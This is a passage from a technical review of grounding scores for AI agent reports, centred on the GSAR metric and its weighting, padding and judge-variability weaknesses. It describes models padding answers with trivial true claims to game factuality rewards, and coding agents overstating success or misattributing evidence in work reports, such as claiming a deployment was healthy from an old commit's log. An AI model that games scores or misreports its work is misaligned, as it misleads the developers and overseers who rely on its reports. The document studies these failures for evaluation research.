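| 0.80 | 0.706 | 0.870 |
| 0.90 | 0.844 | 0.938 |

A report with a uniform score below about 0.706 can't reach 0.80 under any assignment of the default weights, and one above about 0.870 can't fall below 0.80. An organisation that switches from uniform to typed weights should therefore look most closely at reports with uniform scores in between, and it may need to raise its thresholds to stay as strict as before.

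The half penalty for contradictions makes the upper end of that range quite permissive. A report with 12 tool matches and 10 inferences that the evidence contradicts scores 12 / (12 + 0.5 × 0.60 × 10), or exactly 0.80, so it passes even though the evidence conflicts with 45% of its claims. With uniform weights it would score 0.706 and go back for a rewrite.

Typed weighting is stricter than uniform weighting when a report misstates its readings. Suppose a report contains three well-supported inferences, whose weights total 1.80, and one CPU figure that appears in no log. If the figure has the same weight as a tool match, 1.00, the score is 1.80 / 2.80, or 0.643, compared with 0.75 under uniform weighting. The lower score seems right because an invented reading is a serious error that readers have no reason to suspect.

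However, it isn't clear what type an invented reading has. Kamelhar defines the type as the source of a claim's support, and an invented reading has no support. A judge might label it *specific data* because it contains a number, or *inference* because no tool returned it. With the *inference* label, the weights cancel out and the score returns to 0.75. Anyone who uses GSAR should tell the judge to label a faulty claim by what it is presented as, so that a fabricated measurement doesn't get the lower weight of an inference.

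### Replacing observations with inferences

Kamelhar proves six properties of the score. Most are expected of any such measure. For example, the score stays between 0 and 1, and it never falls when a claim moves from ungrounded to grounded. Property 6 separates GSAR from uniform scoring because it states that replacing a grounded tool match with a grounded inference strictly lowers the score. Kamelhar concludes that a system can't replace tool-verified claims with model-inferred ones without a penalty.

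The proof supports a weaker statement. Let T be the supported weight and F the faulty weight, so that S = T / (T + F). Replacing one tool match with an inference reduces T by 0.40, and the score changes by

−0.40 × F / ((T + F) × (T + F − 0.40))

If F is zero, the change is zero. Kamelhar notes in the proof that the score strictly decreases only if the report contains some faulty weight, but omits this condition when stating the property in the main text. A report of ten inferences with no tool output behind them scores 6 / 6, or 1, if the judge accepts them all, which is the same score that ten exact readings would get.

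When a report contains faulty claims, replacing its tool matches with grounded inferences lowers the score slightly. The table shows the effect for a report with eight grounded tool matches and two ungrounded inferences, at GSAR's weight for inferences and at two lower weights.

| Supported claims | Inference weight 0.6 | Inference weight 0.3 | Inference weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tool matches | 0.870 | 0.930 | 0.976 |
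| 4 tool matches, 4 inferences | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.957 |
| 8 inferences | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

At the default weight, the first replacement lowers the score by only 0.006. Replacing all eight observations lowers it by 0.07, and the report still passes.

Lowering the weight of inferences doesn't lower the score of a wholly inferred report. If an organisation that distrusts inferences cuts their weight from 0.6 to 0.1, that report still scores 0.80, because the two faulty inferences lose weight in the same proportion as the sound ones. Reports that contain tool matches score higher than before, because the faulty inferences now count for less relative to the matches. A half-inferred report rises from 0.842 to 0.957, so a setting meant to be stricter makes it easier for that report to pass.

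A swap also lowers the score less when the judge finds fewer faults. This is a problem because a judge can check a reading against a log but often must use its own opinion to decide whether an inference is grounded. If the judge accepts every inference, nothing is left in F and the evidence types have no effect on the score.

GSAR protects better against the swap when the ungrounded claims are observations. If the two ungrounded claims in the example were invented readings with a weight of 1.00, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.762 with four of the eight supported claims inferred, and to 0.706 with all eight inferred. In this case, the system would send the report back for a rewrite after a single swap.

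### Padding a report with safe claims

A writer can also raise the score by keeping every faulty claim and adding harmless ones. Suppose a report has three grounded and two ungrounded claims, all with a tool match's weight of 1.00. It scores 3 / 5, or 0.60, which is low enough for a replan. Now add ten grounded inferences, such as the observation that a busy processor can slow a service down. The score becomes

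(3 + 10 × 0.60) / (5 + 10 × 0.60) = 9 / 11 = 0.818

and the report passes with both ungrounded claims still in it.

Typed weighting makes this kind of padding less efficient, since reaching 0.80 takes nine added inferences, compared with five under uniform weighting. But five added tool matches are also enough under typed weighting, and an agent with access to a monitoring system has an almost unlimited supply of true but irrelevant readings. The report on node X needs only one more complementary finding, such as "a failing disk is also plausible", to raise its score from 0.757 to 3.65 / 4.55, or 0.802.

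Padding can happen by accident when the judge splits sentences finely. Claim 1 could become two claims, that the CPU reached 97% and that it did so at 14:02. If the judge also split claim 2 this way, the report on node X would score 4.75 / 5.65, or 0.841, even though its text was the same. The splitter that Alvarez and colleagues tested often divided claims too finely.

#### Evidence that models learn to pad

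Researchers have seen models exploit uniform scores in this way. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied FActScore, which measures the share of claims that a knowledge source supports. A biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. They trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to write biographies full of obvious facts, which raised its score from 54.0% to 83.0%. Training it to repeat itself raised the score to 78.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with obvious facts.

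Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before scoring. It looks for the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another. A claim counts as more informative the less likely it is to be true of any given person. CORE also discards claims that follow from statements like "this person exists". After filtering, Mistral's obvious biographies scored 36.2% and GPT-2's scored 0.68%. The filter also lowered the scores of ordinary text, from 54.0% to 49.6% for biographies and from 83.4% to 71.3% for medical answers. Jiang and colleagues had no human ratings to show which score in each pair was closer to the truth.

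Models also pad their answers without being asked to. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards for factual answers and tested it on six benchmarks. A judge model also compared each answer with one from the original model.

| Reward during training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
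|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supported share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

When the reward covered both the number of supported claims and their share of all claims, both measures of factuality reached their highest values in the table, but the answers got worse. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding correct general statements with little bearing on the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

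None of these experiments used typed weights, but GSAR's score is also a ratio that rises with every supported claim, so it has the same weakness. The risk is small while GSAR only checks finished reports, because the writing model cannot learn from the score. The risk would grow if developers followed Kamelhar's suggestion to use the score as a training reward, with reports above 0.80 as good examples and those below 0.65 as bad ones. The table suggests that they would need at least a separate reward for relevance.

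Other methods change the scoring so that extra claims bring no benefit. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) credits a part of an answer only if it is both necessary and correct. *GroundedGEO* (2026), a method for re-ranking search results, divides the number of unsupported claims in a result by the largest number of claims in any competing result. If the longest competitor had 20 claims, the padded report above would have a penalty of 2/20 both before and after padding. This works only while the padded text isn't the longest, because otherwise the added claims increase the denominator.

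### Dividing by the number of claims

The swap is cheap because GSAR's weights appear in the denominator as well as the numerator. A weight there doesn't express how far to trust a claim. It sets how much the claim matters to the average, whether the claim turns out to be supported or not. To give inferences less credit, an evaluator can keep the weights in the numerator and divide by the plain number of claims:

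S_fixed = (W(G) + W(K)) / (number of claims)

Locus already contains a simpler check with this structure, which Oracle's *Reasoning* documents. Each claim gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it, and the software averages the scores and calls for a replan if the average is below 0.65. The scores don't depend on evidence type, but an evaluator could multiply each one by a type weight.

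| Report | GSAR | Fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tool matches, 2 ungrounded inferences | 0.870 | 0.80 |
| The same, with 4 of the 8 inferred | 0.842 | 0.64 |
| The same, with all 8 inferred | 0.800 | 0.48 |
| 10 grounded inferences and no faults | 1.000 | 0.60 |
| 3 grounded and 2 ungrounded tool-type claims | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| The same, with 10 grounded inferences added | 0.818 | 0.60 |
| The same, with 10 tool matches added | 0.867 | 0.867 |
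| Node X | 0.757 | 0.56 |

The swap now lowers the score substantially, whether or not the report contains faults. Each replacement in the ten-claim report lowers the score by 0.04, so two replacements lower it slightly more than all of them together do under GSAR. Padding with inferences also stops working, because adding a claim moves the score towards that claim's own weight, but padding with readings works as well as before.

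The fixed denominator also makes the score easier to interpret. If an organisation sets each weight to the measured accuracy of that type of claim, the score estimates the share of claims that are both supported and true. If grounded inferences are right 60% of the time, a score of 0.48 for the wholly inferred report would mean that about 48% of its claims are supported and true. GSAR's score can't be read this way, because it would be 0.80 whether those inferences were right 60% of the time or 10%.

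The most serious drawback of this approach is that a report with no errors can fail because it contains too much reasoning. A report with five tool matches and five grounded inferences scores exactly 0.80. Adding a sixth inference lowers the score to 0.782, even if it is a strict deduction, so a writer could raise the score by deleting it. Incident reports exist to explain what went wrong, and they could become less useful if a list of readings scores higher than a diagnosis.

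Weak evidence and error can also lower a single score by the same amount. A report with ten grounded inferences scores 0.60, as does one with six tool-verified claims and four invented readings. The inferences might need more checks, whereas the invented readings need to be removed. An evaluator can separate these problems by reporting both the share of claims that are supported and the share of supported claims that are tool-verified. For the wholly inferred report in the table's third row, these would be 80% and 0%.

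There are also practical drawbacks. The score now depends on the size of each weight, not just the ratio between weights, so an arbitrary choice distorts it more. GSAR's thresholds would need new values, and contradicted claims would count the same as ungrounded ones unless the evaluator subtracted an extra penalty for them.

### When one claim matters more than the rest

Neither formula accounts for how important a claim is. The documentation for Kamelhar's method introduces GSAR with an example of the kind of overreach it is meant to catch. An agent retrieves three log lines, two metric readings and one alert, then concludes in its report that a configuration change caused an outage, although the evidence shows only that the change came thirty seconds before it.

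GSAR's default settings probably wouldn't stop the report from proceeding. Suppose the report states each of the six facts as one claim and adds the conclusion as an ungrounded inference. Five of the facts are tool matches and one is a signal match. GSAR scores the report at 5.9 / 6.5, or 0.908, so it proceeds. Uniform weighting gives 0.857, and the fixed denominator gives 0.843. All three scores are above 0.80 because six accurate details outnumber one unsupported conclusion, even though an engineer would act on the conclusion.

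One response is to weight claims by importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that existing metrics often miss errors in an answer's key information, and it recommends accounting for importance. In the outage report, the conclusion would have to count about two and a half times as much as an ordinary claim for the GSAR score to fall below 0.80. But in the paper's own words, it is "not entirely clear where the weight values come from". Importance is also probably harder to measure than accuracy, which an organisation can estimate by checking how many past claims were true.

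Weighting by importance can also help account for missing claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds a measure of recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, with more weight on the central ones. This would lower the score of a report that avoids a penalty by leaving out its diagnosis. Measuring recall requires a list of the facts a good answer should contain. Evaluators can compile one for a biography but rarely have one for a new incident.

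A simpler option is to take the main conclusion out of the average and require it to pass on its own. The outage report would then fail, however many accurate log lines it contained. FACTS Grounding fails a whole response if any claim is ungrounded. That rule would also catch the outage report, but it would reject an otherwise sound report over a trivial detail, which could cause an automated system to run another investigation.

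## What happened when the weights were tested

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public collection of short claims with Wikipedia sentences as evidence. Human annotators had marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For every claim, software retrieved the five most similar passages from a database and gave them to a judge model. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judges in separate runs.

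FEVER is an odd dataset for testing weights on tool output, because it contains no tool output. All its evidence is text from Wikipedia, so the judges had to decide what counted as a tool match. The database was also small, with only 59 evidence sentences for the 50-claim run, so most of the five passages probably concerned other claims. It also held the 50 claims themselves, and Kamelhar doesn't describe a filter to stop a claim from being used as evidence for itself.

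The tests used three kinds of text:

- **Single claims:** the judge scored one FEVER claim by itself.
- **Honest summaries:** a model wrote three to five sentences about the claim and the retrieved passages, and the judge split them into three to seven claims.
- **Flawed summaries:** the writing model had instructions to include at least one supported claim, one plausible inference without direct support, and one confident statement that went beyond the evidence.

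The judge labelled each item once, and Kamelhar then calculated the score with GSAR's default weights and again with every weight set to 1. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the weights alone.

### Single claims and honest summaries

Items with a single claim can hardly test the weights, because they score 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 if not, whatever the claim's type. Uniform weighting did not change the numbers of passes, rewrites and replans in a run of 50 claims with GPT-5.4 or in one of 200 with Opus. With 1,000 claims, it lowered the mean score by 0.003 to 0.005. Weighting can only change the score of an item with more than one claim, so the judges must occasionally have split a FEVER claim into parts.

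Honest summaries averaged 0.96 to 0.99 with all four judges, so the weights had almost nothing to act on. Kamelhar calls this a negative result and adds that GSAR correctly does nothing when a text is sound. But an overly lenient judge would produce similar scores, and Kamelhar reports no independent grades for these summaries.

On single claims, the contradiction penalty affected scores more than the weights did. Setting it to 0 raised the mean by 0.058 with three of the judges and by 0.045 with GPT-5.4. Kamelhar presents this agreement as the study's most judge-independent result, but much of it probably comes from a convention in the code. If an item's only claim is contradicted and the penalty is 0, the formula divides zero by zero. GSAR then assigns 0.5, so the item's score rises from 0 to 0.5. If this happened to one claim in ten, the mean would rise by 0.05.

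### Flawed summaries

The flawed summaries gave the weights something to do. These are the results for 200 summaries per judge:

| Judge | Passed | Sent for rewriting | Sent for replanning | Mean score | Change with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 | 0.83 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
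| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 | 0.60 | −0.08 |

The size of the change is well established. With 1,000 summaries, scores fell by 0.043 for GPT-5.4, 0.082 for Sonnet and 0.081 for Opus, and a complete second run gave mean scores within 0.002 of the first. Kamelhar didn't finish the 1,000-summary run with Gemini.

Kamelhar writes that uniform weighting "hurts" the mean score and counts this as the first empirical support for typed weights. But a higher score is better only if it reflects the quality of the summaries, and the model that wrote them was instructed to put unsupported statements in every one. Typed weights raised the mean score of these faulty summaries, which is what the algebra implies when most of the faulty claims are inferences. If we treat each mean as the score of a single summary, the average weight of the faulty claims was about 70% to 80% of that of the supported ones.

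The higher mean doesn't prove that typed weights are worse, either. Suppose faulty claims had 71% of the weight of supported claims in every report. A typed score of 0.80 would then correspond to a uniform score of 0.74, and the two methods would rank all reports in the same order. Typed weighting would have the same effect as uniform weighting with a lower pass mark. Typed weights can improve the ranking only if that percentage varies between reports in a way that reflects their quality, and a change in the mean can't show whether it does.

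In the evaluation plan, Kamelhar proposes a better test and predicts that removing the typed weights would weaken the correlation between GSAR's scores and human ratings. However, the paper reports no correlation between the uniform score and any ratings, human or otherwise.

The test of the complementary class has the same problem. When Kamelhar counted complementary claims as ungrounded, the share of flawed summaries that passed fell by 26 percentage points with GPT-5.4, 7 with Opus and 3 with Sonnet. Kamelhar treats these falls as evidence that the class is useful, although an operator would want fewer flawed summaries to pass. Yet when removing the contradiction penalty let through another 8.5% to 14.2% of the flawed summaries, Kamelhar called the increase score inflation. That reading is right, and it applies equally to the extra flawed summaries that pass because of the complementary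 class.

### The choice of judge

Opus passed 24 of 200 flawed summaries and GPT-5.4 passed 135. Their mean scores differ by 0.23, almost three times the largest effect of the weights. Each run generated its own summaries from the same instructions, so some of this gap may come from differences between the summaries. Even so, an organisation that adjusted its weights carefully and then changed its judge could easily lose the benefit.

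Judges with similar average scores can also give different verdicts. On the same 50 single claims, GPT-5.4, Sonnet and Gemini each passed 16, with mean scores of 0.35 or 0.36, but GPT-5.4 classified 31% of the refuted claims as contradicted, compared with 15% for the other two. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a similar result for two small classifiers judging 9,226 claims. One found support for 51.2% of the claims and the other for 52.1%, but they agreed on only 74.9% of them.

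Even the same judge gave very different results in different runs. In the first run, Opus passed 100 of 200 single claims, and 82 of those passes disappeared when Kamelhar counted complementary claims as ungrounded. In the second run, with 1,000 claims, the same change removed 21 of about 300 passes. The share of refuted claims that Opus classified as contradicted rose from 6% to 37%. Kamelhar recommended a GPT model for catching contradictions after the first run and Opus after the second.

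Kamelhar doesn't explain the difference, but describes a fault that could produce misleading results of this kind. During the larger study, a login problem caused four runs to switch silently from the chosen model to a simple set of rules, and the output looked like genuine agreement between judges. Kamelhar found the fault by looking for a phrase that only the rules produced, and discarded those runs. Kamelhar doesn't mention doing the same check for the earlier Opus run.

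### Comparing the scores with another model's grades

Kamelhar had no human grades, so Opus 4.7 graded 50 single claims and 50 flawed summaries for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. GSAR had used GPT-5.4 as its judge for all of them. Opus graded each set twice, once with a strict general prompt and once with a prompt that described the viewpoint of a diagnostic engineer. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if GSAR and the grader put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

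| Text | Grader's prompt | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Agreement on what should pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | Strict | +0.53 | 0.34 to 0.70 | 100% |
| Single claims | Engineer | +0.25 | −0.04 to 0.53 | 68% |
| Flawed summaries | Strict | −0.24 | −0.49 to 0.02 | 48% |
| Flawed summaries | Engineer | −0.25 | −0.51 to 0.00 | 50% |

The perfect agreement on single claims isn't independent confirmation, because Opus's grading prompt for those items included GSAR's own breakdown of the claim. Opus could see how GPT-5.4 had classified it. For the summaries, Opus read the text itself.

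On flawed summaries, GSAR, if anything, gave higher scores to the summaries that Opus graded lower. The intervals are wide enough that there may be no relation, and Opus graded 49 of the 50 summaries 3 or lower, which left little variation to rank. But the intervals exclude the clearly positive correlation that a useful score should have.

Kamelhar attributes much of the mismatch to the statements of absence that GPT-5.4 often credited as negative evidence. In an invented example, a report with two tool matches and one ungrounded inference scores 2 / 2.60, or 0.769, and needs a rewrite. Adding one true statement about something the passages don't mention adds 0.70 to the numerator and denominator. The score rises to 2.70 / 3.30, or 0.818, and the report passes with the ungrounded inference still in it.

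Kamelhar suggests lowering the weight of negative evidence. At a weight of 0.30, the same report would score 0.793 and fail, but a second statement of absence would raise its score to 0.813. Kamelhar also suggests a stricter judge or a separate consistency check. The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 summaries contained such statements, so it's unclear how much they contributed to the problem.

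### The comparison with HHEM and Ragas

Kamelhar also ran two existing methods on 200 FEVER claims. One was HHEM-2.1-Open, a small classifier from Vectara that scores how well a source supports a statement. The other was the Ragas faithfulness score, with GPT-5.4 as its judge. HHEM caught all the refuted claims and Ragas caught 63%, while GSAR with GPT-5.4 caught 24%.

These figures measure different things. HHEM and Ragas were counted as catching a refuted claim if they scored it below 0.5, but GSAR had to classify it as contradicted. A refuted claim that GSAR classified as ungrounded would score 0 and trigger a replan, yet still count as a miss. HHEM also had an advantage because it was trained on FEVER.

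A fairer comparison would count the refuted claims each method let through. Kamelhar reports an overall accuracy of 86% for HHEM and 88% for Ragas, but gives no figure for GSAR. Since Ragas uses uniform weighting, that figure would at least have shown whether the more complicated method was more accurate on the same claims.

### Weights tested against human labels

*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) combined three kinds of evidence and compared the results with human judgments. Kaman used 1,350 answers in which people had already marked the unsupported passages, and divided the answers into 201,782 links between words, such as "fire" and "extinguish". Of these links, 7.4% touched a marked passage. Kaman rated each link by the model's confidence in its words, whether the source supported the sentence, and whether ten other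 answers to the same prompt agreed with it.

A Z-number pairs a value with a measure of its reliability. Kaman's method converts each kind of evidence into amounts of positive evidence r and negative evidence s, then calculates

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For the source check, r is ten times the probability that the source supports the sentence, and s is ten times the probability that the source contradicts it. If those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, uncertainty is 0.17. If both are 0.05, because the source doesn't cover the subject, uncertainty is 0.67. When the method combines the three results, it gives more weight to the less uncertain ones. The weight of the source check can therefore differ between sentences, whereas GSAR gives all claims of the same type the same weight.

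The table shows how well several versions ranked the links. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported link receives a higher risk than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Source check alone | 0.767 |
| Plain average of the three risks | 0.787 |
| Kaman's method with constant uncertainty | 0.778 |
| Kaman's method | 0.793 |
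| A combination trained on the human labels | 0.802 |

Accounting for reliability improved the ranking by 0.015, but the full method beat a plain average by only about 0.005. For single words instead of links, the plain average was better by 0.010. Kaman also tried 36 settings for how much evidence the source check and the comparison with other answers each contribute. Scores ranged from 0.746 to 0.798. Poor settings did worse than the source check alone, and the best barely improved on the original. FRANQ's gains over other methods were also mostly small.

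The best weights also depended on the task. The source check alone beat the full method by 0.015 to 0.030 on question answering, but lost by 0.074 to 0.096 when the source was structured data. All the answers came from older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

Medicine offers a case where two kinds of evidence can conflict. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, check claims against retrieved passages and against a knowledge graph, which is a database of relations such as "drug A treats disease B". If p is the probability that the passages support a claim and s is the graph's score for it, the combined score is

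P = σ(β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s))

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), σ converts the result back to a probability, and β is the weight of the text. In their main example, an answer states that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The passages give p = 0.93 because they don't mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous complication, while the graph gives s = 0.05. Ji and colleagues report a combined score of 0.18, low enough to correctly reject the claim.

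That result needs a text weight of about 0.26. At their recommended weight of 0.7, the formula gives 0.72, and the dangerous claim passes their threshold of 0.5. They also recommend rescaling the graph's scores first, which could change this result. But then the effect of a 0.7 weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies.

They also tested a gated version, which uses the graph only when the text strongly supports a claim (p above 0.7) and the graph strongly opposes it (s below 0.3). On average across their three main answer-writing models, 19.9% of claims were labelled as contradicted with text alone, 21.1% with a small graph called DRKG, 20.4% with a larger one called BioPortal, and 15.0% with BioPortal and gating.

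These averages point more to gating than to the difference in coverage between the two graphs, which Ji and colleagues emphasise. Their headline rise from 29.2% to 34.2% with DRKG matches their tables only if the average includes a fourth model that they had excluded for producing poor output. Output with a lower share of contradicted claims also isn't necessarily more accurate.

For that they had human annotators label 86 claims on which the text-only and combined methods disagreed. According to the paper, the annotators agreed with the combined method on 69.8% and with text alone on 63.4%. These figures can't both be right for these claims. One method accepted each claim and the other rejected it, so an annotator could agree with only one of them, and the percentages can't total more than 100%. The annotators were also told to judge only from the retrieved passages. They could check whether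 a claim was faithful to the passages, but they couldn't credit the graph for catching a false claim that the passages supported, as in the aspirin example.

### Reporting each kind of evidence separately

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by publishing a separate figure for each kind of claim. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with SeekBench, a benchmark for agents that answer questions by searching. SeekBench measures how often the retrieved evidence supports each of three kinds of reasoning step: combining information, planning the next search, and assessing what the agent still doesn't know. Experts labelled 190 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 runs by small agents. The model's labels agreed well with the experts' (a kappa of 0.73).

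An agent called Search-R1 scored 0.63 for combining information but only 0.08 over all its steps. The lower score suggests that it almost never uses its evidence, while the higher one suggests that it uses evidence fairly well when drawing conclusions. Another test favours the latter interpretation. When Search-R1 wrote answers from evidence that other agents had collected, it raised their scores by an average of 1.27 points out of 100, the largest gain among the four agents tested in that role.

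The low overall score comes partly from the labelling rules. Under SeekBench's prompt, the judge must mark a step as ungrounded if it contains a plan but no factual claim. "Next I should search for the director's birthplace" therefore counts against the agent, although it makes no claim that needs support. Reporting the types separately makes this easier to notice, but planning steps still need a "no factual claim" label like the one in FACTS Grounding.

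*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) profiles answers about places in a similar way. It separates claims based on the supplied description from those the model added, and checks whether each claim is correct. This shows how much of an answer came from the description, how often the model misread it, and how often the model's additions were false.

Kaman found that a single number discards information about why a link is unsupported. Among unsupported links, the uncertainty value distinguished contradictions from inventions with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.602 for the overall risk. The distinction matters to reviewers, who can check a contradiction against the source but may need a new search for an invention.

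### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies tests whether weighting claims by evidence type ranks reports better than counting them equally. The uniform score can't be assumed to work either. Khatchadourian calls its formula "a target, not a validated grader" and recommends calibrating any automatic grader against judgments made for the specific task.

A suitable experiment would use reports from agents with real tools and complete logs, including sound and faulty reports in realistic proportions. Engineers would grade the reports without seeing the judge's labels. Researchers would then calculate typed, uniform and fixed-denominator scores from the same set of judge labels and compare each ranking with the engineers' grades. They would also set the pass marks so that every method passed the same number of reports, then count the faulty ones among them. Otherwise, a more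 lenient method could look better just because it passes more. Repeating the comparison with several judges would show whether any advantage depends on the judge model.

Kamelhar proposes part of this as future work, using human grading and incidents from AIOpsLab, a test environment for agents that manage cloud systems. The sample would need to be larger than 50 reports. About 400 would narrow the margin of error on a single correlation to roughly 0.1, although fewer might be enough to compare two scores on the same reports. GSAR's documentation recommends calibrating each deployment on 100 to 200 human-graded reports, so organisations that do this could pool their results.

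Kamelhar's software saved the judge's labels for every item, and Opus has already graded 100 of the items, so a first step would be to recalculate GSAR's scores for those 100 with every weight set to 1. This would need no new grading, and it would show whether typed weights moved GSAR's scores closer to Opus's grades or further away.

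## When a claim passes as checked but was not

Typed weighting gives the most credit to claims that match a tool's output, so it depends on those matches being genuine. But a claim can go beyond what a tool's result showed, even when the tool ran correctly and returned a good result. Much of the evidence for this comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a developer and then report on their work.

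### What coding agents report about their work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents' work reports with the agents' logs. They call a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the logs or goes beyond what the logs establish.

The study started with 1,221 passages from real conversations that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. It included a claim only if the user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem. Dropping cases with missing records left 395 claims. The logs were not enough to establish what had happened in 56 of these. Two authors independently sorted the other 339 into 11 subtypes within four categories, with an average kappa of 0.76.

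| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when part of the page still had its old controls |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A guess about why audio was silent, stated as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix "already on" a set of changes that had been final for over an hour before the fix existed |

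The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. Overstated success has three subtypes: 110 claims that work was complete when a required part was missing, 71 claims that the code would behave a certain way under conditions it didn't handle, and 56 claims that something worked, based on an intermediate result.

The 69.3% covers only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users soon find out when a feature doesn't work but may never learn that an agent misread a log, so overstated success is probably overrepresented.

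To measure how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, which yielded 435 work reports. One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They did not call a claim unfaithful merely because a test was missing. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

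The sessions came from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies. Some claims stayed unresolved because the records were inadequate, and a few of those may also have been unfaithful.

When users challenged these errors, the follow-up took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes.

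### A passing test and a healthy service

A developer was using an agent to fix a plugin that hung when a program called OpenCode started. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested its initialisation with a mock client, a stand-in for OpenCode's real services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should "start normally". The developer tried it immediately, and it hung again.

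The test result was real, and a claim that the plugin had initialised with a mock client would have been a tool match. The claim about normal startup was an inference that relied on the unstated premise that OpenCode's services would behave like the mock. The agent did write "should", but Yang and colleagues judged that its closing assurance was stronger than that.

In another case, an agent sent a fix to a production service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The log contained a healthy result, but for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started.

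This error is harder to catch because the claim reads like a plain observation. A judge that searched the log for a healthy deployment would find one, and GSAR would give the claim its full weight of 1.00. Routing the claim to the right source, as ProvenanceGuard tries to do, wouldn't help because both versions belonged to the same service. To catch the error, the judge would have to compare the commit in the health result with the commit that contained the fix.

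Even an exact quotation can leave a claim unsupported. One agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and filtered the output so that only this line remained: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean". Biome can print that line even when it finds problems, and a later run did find a formatting error.

Yang and colleagues suggest that agents state the conditions of each check and what remains to be checked. The report on the plugin would then contain one claim about the mock client, which the log supports, and a note that startup in OpenCode still needed testing. Separating the observation from the open question would also make an evaluator's job easier.

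### The cost of demanding a check for everything

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log that preceded it. Its instructions draw on their categories. For example, it checks whether a result belongs to the version that the report names. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

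They compared the two on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |
| Average F1 for the two kinds of claim | 93.06% | 80.42% |

About a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. A strong model with no further guidance missed 40% of these, while FaithDetector missed 13%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories, because FaithDetector also had to judge claims one by one and the baseline didn't. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors the detector makes.

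One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned npm, a program that installs JavaScript packages and normally lists their exact versions in a file called package-lock.json. An agent reported that an installation had generated this file. According to the log, the folder didn't contain the file beforehand, and the installation there succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

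The alarm has some basis, since users can configure npm not to write the file. But the inference is far safer than the one about the plugin, and a detector that treats the two alike makes developers investigate alarms for no benefit. FaithDetector raised about one false alarm for every ten reports. That is a small burden for one developer, but to avoid every such alarm, an agent would need to confirm the ordinary effects of each command it ran.

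The same problem affects typed weights. GSAR would probably classify the npm claim as an inference with a weight of 0.60, although it is almost certainly true. An agent could raise the weight to 1.00 by listing the folder's contents, but this would tell the developer almost nothing new. Yang and colleagues recommend that reviewers check most carefully the claims that determine what they accept, merge or deploy. By that standard, the commit behind a health check is more likely to be worth rechecking than the lock file.

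### Claims that nothing was found

A claim of absence rests on a search that came back empty, and its value depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it existed. If a page doesn't exist, a search for it will come back empty. If the page does exist, the search comes back empty only when it misses it. The likelihood ratio in favour of absence is therefore

LR = 1 / P(the search misses the page if it exists)

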